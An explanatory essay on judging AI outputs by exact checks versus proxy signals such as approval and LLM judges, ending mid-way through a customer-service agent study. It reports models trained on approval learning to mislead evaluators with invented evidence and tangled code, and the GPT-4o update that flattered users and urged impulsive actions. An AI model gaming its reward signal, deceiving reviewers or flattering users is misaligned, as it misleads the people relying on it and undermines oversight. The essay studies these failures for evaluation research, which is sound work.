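# Exact verification versus proxy signals in judging AI outputs

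## Exact checks, proxy signals and coverage

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write software and draft legal and medical documents, and anyone who relies on the results needs a way to tell whether they are correct. Sometimes a simple procedure can establish this, such as looking up whether a cited court case exists or compiling a formal proof. More often people rely on something easier to see than correctness, such as a user's satisfaction, a persuasive explanation or a favorable rating from a second model. Most outputs contain some claims that can be checked exactly and others that can't, so a reader has to decide how far a few checked claims should raise their trust in the rest.

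In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks a model whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. The model cites a journal article on running costs, calculates that a £12,000 pump saving £800 a year would pay for itself in 15 years, and recommends buying one.

A bibliographic database can show whether an article with that title, authors and year exists, and a text search can show whether it contains a sentence the model quotes. A calculator can confirm that 12,000 divided by 800 is 15. But someone has to read the article to find out whether it supports the claim, and someone who knows the house has to judge whether £800 is a sensible estimate. No exact procedure can check the recommendation the homeowner asked for, because it depends on how long they mean to stay, on gas prices a decade from now and on what else they could do with the money.

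### The basic terms

*Ground truth* is whether the output is correct, or whether the model did the task, regardless of what anyone thinks. An *exact check* is a procedure, such as a database lookup, a test run or a proof checker, that gives a definite pass or fail on a stated property. A *proxy signal* is something easier to observe than correctness that people use in its place, such as approval, fluency or a model's rating.

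The word "stated" matters in the definition of an exact check because people easily read more into a pass than the check settles. For example, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations whose source does not exist from citations whose source exists but does not back the claim. The paper also reports earlier results on the second problem for deep research agents, which are systems that search the web and write a report with references. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Looking up whether each source exists would have passed many of the unsupported citations. Measuring support requires a proxy. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tests 14 models on 130 research queries, uses a language model to compare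 each claim with its source, after a manual review of 50 to 100 of that model's verdicts.

*Soundness* is the property that whatever passes a check really has the property the check is for. The idea has an exact form in the theory of interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a verifier over several rounds of questions. As *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets it out, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most

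$$q^T,$$

where *q*, which is less than 1, is the chance that a falsehood slips through one round and *T* is the number of rounds. If *q* is one half, ten rounds bring the bound below one in a thousand. The companion property, completeness, is that true claims pass. A language model acting as the verifier guarantees neither. Near the limit of its competence it may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one.

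Exact lookups can also be incomplete. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers were phantoms. A re-audit of 50 surveys, using reference lists from their source files, put the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%. The 17% figure came from how the tool extracted and classified citations. When fabrications are that rare, a checker that wrongly flags even 1% of real references produces several false alarms for every fabricated reference it catches.

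*Coverage* is the share of important claims or requirements that exact checks test. Someone has to decide which ones are important, so coverage is less exact than the checks themselves. In the heat pump answer, the checks test most of the sentences but very little of what the decision depends on.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a judge, human or machine, accepts as right. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with lawyers' use of AI, measures reliance with two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. The false acceptance rate is one minus the second rate. It should be reported with the first, since a lawyer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but gets no benefit from the tool. A single agreement score is also not enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that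 people working with an accurate system can perform well by always following it, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

An *accepted fabrication* is an invented or false claim that someone relies on after it gets past whatever method people used to judge it, such as an invented case cited in a court filing. *Overtrust* is relying on an output more than its reliability warrants. It concerns conduct more than feeling, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly treats overreliance as a behaviour distinct from trust. Someone who feels suspicious of a chatbot but pastes its answer into a report has still relied on it. One accepted error does not prove overtrust, because a person who uses a source that is right 99% of the time will occasionally accept a mistake and may be right to keep using the source.

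### LLM judges and training signals

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that someone asks to rate or approve another model's output. Such judges are cheap and fast, and companies use them widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them over about 541,000 judgments. They compared raw agreement with human labels against Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

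$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, at 0.511, and matched the experts 84.9% of the time. The raw figure overstates how well the judge agrees with the experts, though some of the gap between it and kappa probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

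Repeating the question does not expose every fault in a judge. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts each time they saw the same pair, but their verdicts strongly favoured whichever answer was in a particular position. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges, which largely removes the older worry that judges prefer longer answers. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labelled for objective correctness rather than taste, kappa ranged from 0.271 for the worst judge to 0.875 for the best, Claude Opus 4.6. An LLM judge's approval is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured that judge on that kind of question.

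Developers also use both kinds of signal to train models. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for the main model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these reward models as proxies for the true objective. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the same training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function returns a pass or a fail, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or checking whether a reply obeys a stated constraint. Developers of coding models use automated tests for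 the same purpose.

### A ladder of verification signals

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, sorts exact checks and proxies into eight tiers of strength, based on their soundness and resistance to gaming. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for a system to pass without establishing the claim.

| Tier | Verification signal | Example |
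|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof, checked by a proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests; rewards for reasoning steps | Coding agents |
| III | Physical measurement or simulation | Self-driving laboratories |
| IV | Grounding in citations and sources | Deep research agents |
| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | Research loops driven by an internal score |
| VI | Human expert judgment | Human–AI collaboration |
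| VII | Agreement between agents; logs | Multi-agent frameworks |
| VIII | The model's own judgment | LLM judges |

In the top tier, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however confidently it is written. A test (tier II) shows that a program behaves correctly on the inputs tested. A measurement (tier III) can show that a material conducts, even if the system invented its explanation of why. Ding and colleagues rank citation below execution because a conclusion can be wrong even when its source is real and accurately cited. In their example, a diagnosis points to a real shadow on a chest X-ray but names the wrong disease.

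Ding and colleagues rank human experts low, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in its own hierarchy of verification methods, calls review by a domain expert the "gold standard" for high-stakes decisions. The two schemes mostly rank different things. Ding and colleagues' ladder ranks checks by how independent they are of the system under test, and a clever or fluent system can mislead an expert in a way that it cannot mislead a compiler. But an expert can assess the whole heat pump question, including the advice, which a compiler cannot do. The ladder ranks soundness and leaves out coverage, so a tier I check on a trivial claim may be worth less to the user than a tier VI opinion on the important one. It also does not rank average accuracy. A strong LLM judge could well be more accurate than a careless set of tests on a given task, though it would lack the guarantee that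 the tests provide for the cases they cover.

Tiers apply to individual claims, and one system usually makes claims on several tiers. A theorem-proving system has tier I support for a proof that Lean accepts, but the support for its claim that the formal statement captures the theorem the mathematician had in mind may be no better than a model's opinion. Ding and colleagues describe a recurring failure in which the best-supported part of an output makes the interpretive part next to it seem more credible. In the heat pump answer, the real article and the correct division make the advice look sounder than anyone has shown it to be.

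*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) addresses this directly with a shorter scale that grades evidence as decisive, bounded or analytic. Decisive evidence comes from a procedure that settles the requirement as written, bounded evidence from a sound test of something narrower, and analytic evidence from a disciplined reading of the code. The label VERIFIED requires decisive evidence throughout. Weaker evidence can qualify for SUPPORTED, and the certificate then lists the assumptions a sceptic would have to grant. This is more useful to a reader than a single grade because it shows where exact verification ends.

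### How a proxy separates from ground truth

A proxy can fail because it measures something other than correctness. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses people's votes between answers from models with web search. Voters preferred answers with more citations. In the statistical model of their votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, which is practically the same. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The votes reflected the presence of citations, which a model can supply without being right.

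A proxy can also fail because the judge hasn't seen the evidence. Often the evidence is available but few people look at it. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) finds that fewer than a quarter of users on any platform hovered over a reference. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where about 22% hovered and 12% clicked. Satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references. In other settings, the judge can't see the evidence at all. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only the visible output of its program. The agent never completed a full task. Many different internal faults produce the same visible symptom, so even careful reviewers could not have identified the cause from the output. When people could also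 see the code, the work began to converge on a solution.

The remaining cause is that someone optimises for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper studies a very simple model,

$$M = G + \xi,$$

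in which *M* is the measured score, *G* the true goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between them. Suppose *G* and *ξ* are independent and both follow the normal bell curve with mean zero. Then the expected true quality of an output that scores *m* is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2},$$

where the two *σ*² are the variances. With equal variances an output that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2. The score exaggerates, but picking higher scores still picks better outputs, and the paper accordingly finds only a very weak form of the law in the normal case.

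If the discrepancy instead has a heavier tail than the goal, enormous discrepancies are rare but much less rare than enormous quality, and the highest scores belong mostly to outputs with a very large *ξ*. With power-law tails, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers can turn negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, where the correlation fades to zero and further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where further optimisation makes the true result worse. Training on approval amounts to searching a vast number of possible outputs for those that people like. If a few outputs please people enormously for reasons unrelated to correctness, a strong enough search will find them. Which kind of tail human approval has is an empirical question.

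*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), and two of them apply here. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held, which is harder to foresee because the problem doesn't show up in ordinary outputs. The other two are causal, where someone raises the proxy without changing what produces the goal, and adversarial, where an agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. Exact checks are subject to the same problems. A sound check on a fifth of the requirements is a proxy for the whole, and a system under pressure to pass it may neglect the rest.

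### Coverage and what gets through

The effect of coverage on accepted fabrications is a matter of multiplication. If exact checks catch every false claim they reach, then

$$A = F \times u \times a,$$

where *A* is the number of false claims that readers accept, *F* the number of false claims, *u* the share of them that the checks leave untested, and *a* the rate at which readers accept false claims that no check has tested.

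The following numbers are illustrative. Of 1,000 claims 200 are false, and readers accept 70% of the false claims that they cannot check.

| What the exact checks cover | False claims left unchecked | Share of these accepted | False claims that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| A random 20% | 160 | 70% | 112 |
| A random 20%, and readers trust the rest more | 160 | 87.5% | 140 |
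| A random half | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| A random 90% | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Half of all claims, but only a tenth of the false ones | 180 | 70% | 126 |

If checks are random and readers' acceptance rate *a* stays the same, more coverage means readers accept fewer false claims. But the checks may also raise *a*. At 20% coverage they remove 40 false claims, and if their presence makes readers accept more than 87.5% of the remaining 160, more false claims get through than with no checks. In general, the break-even acceptance rate under random checking is the old rate divided by the share left unchecked, here 0.7/0.8. It reaches 100% at 30% coverage, so in this example checks can increase the number of false claims accepted above the original 140 only when coverage is below 30%.

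The last row of the table is probably closer to practice than the random ones, because exact checks go where a lookup or a test is available, and models may well make fewer mistakes there. In that row, checking half the claims reduces the number of accepted falsehoods only from 140 to 126. Of the 500 unchecked claims, 180 are false, or 36%, compared with 20% in the original batch, so readers ought to trust the unchecked half less. If they trust it slightly more, accepting 78% of its false claims instead of 70%, the benefit of the checks is gone.

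The best-known evidence on whether people react like this comes from news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones and rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones. Because coverage was high, the labels still lowered the average across all false headlines to about 21%. At low coverage the benefit could be smaller. A rise in the same proportion would take the 70% in the worked example to about 85%, and 136 false claims would get through at 20% coverage, compared with 140 with no checks. Scaling the odds of acceptance instead gives about 76% and 121 claims, so these figures indicate only the rough size of the effect.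 Deciding to share a headline is also different from relying on an AI's answer.

Part of the extra trust is reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that even a rational reader should raise their belief in a headline without a warning, since it may have passed a check. In the worked example, if someone checks a random half of the claims and silently deletes the false ones, 900 claims remain, of which 100, or 11%, are false, and readers are right to trust the batch more than before. If the checked claims are visibly marked instead, the unmarked ones are still 20% false, and any added trust in them is overtrust. People seem to understand this when the marking is clear. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, so that a missing stamp clearly meant nobody had checked, people were no longer more willing to share unstamped headlines,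 and were even slightly less willing.

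## Training on human approval: a controlled study and the GPT-4o rollback

In the worked example above, readers accepted 70% of the false claims that no check had tested, and only the presence of checks changed that rate. Training can also change it, because RLHF rewards answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong ones. If training makes wrong answers more convincing but not rarer, readers will accept more of them, even with the same readers and checks.

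### A controlled experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks where people's verdicts could be compared with the truth. The paper distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is correctness itself. The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that verdict. The model learns only from the training reward, because paying people to judge every output during training would cost too much. The worry is that the model will exploit weaknesses that the training reward shares with people.

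The reading task, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, APPS, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

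For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people judge code. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). This reward is technically an exact check, but it covers only about two tests in 34.

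Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers in the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience judged programs. They had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program. The freelancers had the passage, though they could read perhaps a fifth of it in 3 minutes, and the students could run the programs on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

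| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but false acceptance rose by 24.1 points in the first and 18.3 in the last. Wen and colleagues computed false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. In the first setting, people were wrong more than half the time, although part of this comes from counting "unsure" as a rejection. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds against 540) and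 wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten still made more mistakes, so laziness doesn't explain the result either.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the model became more convincing after RLHF. Both versions invented evidence on the reading task, but the original model's evidence was sometimes nonsense or supported the other option, while the RLHF model's was more convincing. In one case the RLHF model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

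The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students stopped trying to follow the code and relied on three to five tests of their own. Wrong programs often passed all of these. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy for the students to find. The students' tests were sound for the inputs they covered, but those inputs were a small part of the problem, and the students concluded from the passes that the program handled the rest correctly.

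Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness itself, meaning the right option in the reading task or a program that passed every APPS test. People judged a subset of 160 questions. Correctness went up this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than under the training proxies. In the reading task, the reward didn't depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and people often chose "unsure". On programs, people became more confident and better calibrated. So the misleading outputs came from what these particular proxies rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

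### The dispute over the result

How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is contested. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded plausible. The code also cut the passage given to the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original run, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

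They then fixed the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the old Llama model with a newer one that could handle long texts, and required the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. To see how much the passage mattered, they cut it again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they found no "reward hacking", which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, which is close to the pattern in the original study.

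In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers were. For the programming task, they found that the study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code, but they did not test whether it did.

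The original team replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, since a reviewer in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article. They added that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they had not prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. The critics answer that the paper never mentions these choices and presents its training as standard practice.

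The critics seem right about the word "standard", and the effect sizes probably don't carry over to a well-run pipeline. But the reading task still supports a narrower finding, that when the judge supplying the reward can't see the evidence, the model learns arguments that also mislead people who have the evidence but little time to read it. The critique also means that the control run doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correctness instead of approval, because that run also replaced an uninformed judge with a fully informed one. The repaired run suggests that the missing information caused much of the harm, and that approval from a judge who has read the passage can be a fairly good signal on questions like these.

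A separate experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with statements that are literally true) all became more common.

### Whether explanations expose errors

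The repaired run measured how often the model was right, but not whether people could tell when it was wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate quality called error verifiability, defined as how well a model's explanation lets a reader judge whether its answer is correct.

To measure it, they have raters judge each answer first on its own and then with the explanation attached. They use the first judgments to sort the answers into four groups.

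| The model's answer | Verdict on the bare answer | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (false positive, FP) | Exposes the error |
| Wrong | Rejected (true negative, TN) | Leaves the rejection standing |
| Right | Rejected (false negative, FN) | Shows that the answer is right |
| Right | Accepted (true positive, TP) | Raises no needless doubt |

The score for a cell is the share of correct verdicts once raters have the explanation, and the overall metric is the plain average of the four:

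$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right).$$

With equal weights, a rater who accepts everything gets a balanced score of only 0.5, even when the model is usually right. That rater gets full marks in the two lower rows and zero in the two upper ones. In the upper rows, the false acceptance rate is one minus the score.

In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, ten from each cell. Their accuracy was 0.836 without explanations and 0.809 with them. Each student gave eight verdicts in each condition, so about 127 of 152 verdicts were correct without explanations and 123 with them. That difference is too small to establish that explanations do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. These students had passed a placement test and could work out much of the mathematics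 themselves. Three small language models that had to answer without reasoning went from 0.550 to 0.848 when they saw the explanation. Explanations seem to help most when a judge has little else to go on, but such a judge is also poorly equipped to notice when an explanation is wrong.

All the larger comparisons use those three models as raters. Their agreement with the students had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, so the figures are a rough guide to how people would rate.

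Zhu and colleagues followed two open models through their training. One of them, Tulu 3.1 8B, improved its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 0.659 to 0.822 when its developers trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. But of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, the share they rejected after reading the explanation fell from 0.717 to 0.602 (first row of the table). The proposed reason is that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes cues that would have revealed the errors.

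Problem difficulty is another possible reason. The model made about half as many mistakes after preference training, and the ones that remained were probably on harder problems, where errors are subtler. Sorting answers by the bare verdict controls for some of this difficulty, but probably not all. A cleaner test would compare explanations from before and after training on questions the model got wrong both times, as Wen and colleagues did.

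Among seven models of different sizes, the more accurate ones generally had lower verifiability, again mostly on wrong answers. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had 90% accuracy and the highest verifiability score on a set of harder mathematics problems. Lower verifiability also does not necessarily mean that raters accept more errors. On the arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3 gets about 41 answers in 1,000 wrong, and raters accept 74% to 93% of these, depending on the row, or 30 to 38 errors. Tulu gets 118 wrong, and raters accept 23% to 49%, or 27 to 58 errors. DeepSeek-V3 makes fewer mistakes, but they are much harder to catch, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A reader who checked its answers less carefully because it is more accurate would accept more errors.

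Changing the style of an explanation did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered the balanced score on the arithmetic problems. Hedging only the answers a model was least confident about did no better than hedging all of them, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

Two methods did help, and both bring in information from outside the original explanation. *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares the answer with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrites the explanation to show where they disagree. It raised the score on mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08 but did not work reliably on factual questions, where comparing answers doesn't reveal which fact is false. *Oracle-rephrase* breaks the explanation into separate claims, has a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judge each one, and inserts a visible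 note beside any claim that the stronger model judged wrong or could not verify. It raised the score on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09. The stronger model's judgments are still a proxy, but the notes separate unverified claims from those that passed. In the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, a clear separation like this stopped people from trusting unchecked items more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

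Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for feedback from users, which they distinguish from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF. The best-known case of such training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please and agree is usually called *sycophancy*.

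OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

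OpenAI has not disclosed how it weighted the signals, but invented numbers can show how this works. Suppose someone shares a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, training favours the frank reply. Once the thumbs-up signal carries more than about 29% of the total weight, training favours the flattering one, even though the primary signal still ranks the two correctly.

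The update then went through several kinds of review:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, where a small share of users get the new version, people seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some worried about tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.
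- No evaluation that could affect the launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI chose the favourable A/B test results over the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". The tests were weaker evidence than they looked. They measured side-by-side preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just trained the model to do well on that feedback. A good feedback score therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the same measure served as both the target and the test.

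OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may well be a better proxy, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with wrong advice. On 2 May, OpenAI went further, saying it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on proxy measurements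 or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised an optional early-testing phase for users, more weight for hands-on testing, broader automated evaluations and fuller release notes.

This account comes from OpenAI itself and gives no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how much the thumbs signal contributed. Outsiders can't tell whether the new reward, the memory changes or the combination mattered most. The account is fairly good evidence about the review process, since OpenAI had little reason to invent doubts that it had overruled. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but it is unknown how many of them acted on something the model should not have endorsed.

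### Sycophancy has no single exact check

The lack of an exact check was part of the problem, but no single check could have covered all of sycophancy. Tests can settle parts of it, such as whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. But much of what went wrong in April 2025 concerned encouragement and advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that answers "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting them, and there is no database of right answers to check that reply against.

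Different tests also rank assistants differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to agree at almost any cost, and one given no special instructions. The two agreeable versions validated users equally often, in 94.3% of replies. But when given each side of the same quarrel in turn, the strongly agreeable version told both parties they were not at fault in 62.7% of cases, compared with 40.7% for the gently agreeable one. The version with no special instructions was the most consistent in giving warmer feedback on a piece of work when users said they liked it. A developer who tracked only one of these scores could miss a problem that another would reveal.

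### Whether people rate agreement higher

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues ran the largest experiments on this, with 2,405 people across three experiments and analyses registered in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns.

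In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, both in the live chats and in the imagined conflict. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The live chats with that model left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The study had only a weak standard for who was right, since a Reddit verdict is itself a form of approval and the real conflicts had no verdict at all. The ratings show that people prefer replies that side with them, but they can't show that a particular reply was wrong.

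Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one. On neutral questions without pressure, all four versions scored about the same. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The accuracy-first version also scored lowest for respect, although its instructions told it to be respectful.

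The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show people preferring a false answer to a true one. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately in one experiment and found that it made no significant difference to how far the replies swayed people's judgment of the conflict, which suggests that agreement has an effect that tone alone doesn't explain. But the accurate version's low ratings were of the assistant itself, which that result doesn't cover.

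More flattery does not always earn more approval. In the study by Naveed and Fain, neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people rated neutral or affirming replies higher than critical ones, but that ratings fell again once the replies became sycophantic. Users may well give lower ratings when they notice flattery, in which case the gap between approval and accuracy comes mostly from ordinary agreeableness that they don't notice.

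The comparisons that developers collect for training contain a similar, uneven bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Penalising all agreement would therefore penalise many correct answers. To penalise only unwarranted agreement, developers need a reward that depends on whether the user is right, which a thumbs-up does not indicate.

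## Customer-service agents: satisfied users and failed tasks

A user's thumbs-up is easier to audit in customer service than in advice, where there is often no record of what the right advice would have been. When a customer asks to cancel a flight or exchange a lamp, the company's database should record the change, so it is possible to check whether an AI agent (a language model that can look up and change records through software tools) made the right one. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used such records to measure how well user satisfaction predicts whether the agent completed the task.

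### The release test and the database check

Companies often change the model, prompt or tools behind these agents. Testing every version on people is slow, so many developers automate the test. One language model plays the customer, with an assigned request and personality, and talks to each candidate agent. An LLM judge scores the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the highest average score. This costs a few cents per transcript. Developers usually validate the judge by showing that its scores agree with people's satisfaction ratings, which shows that it measures satisfaction.

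Bodhwani and colleagues compared these scores with an exact check from τ²-bench, a public benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Each task consists of a customer's request, a policy that the agent must follow and the state the database should be in afterwards. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the expected one. Airline tasks can also require the agent's replies to include certain information, and in some retail tasks a language model checks the replies against a given statement. The agent has to pass every check in the task.

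The main test used 14 models from six developers, most of them at two settings for randomness. This gave 25 agent configurations and 3,691 usable transcripts. Language models rated the transcripts in two ways:

- The *informed judge* played an operations supervisor. It saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and its instructions put policy and task resolution first.
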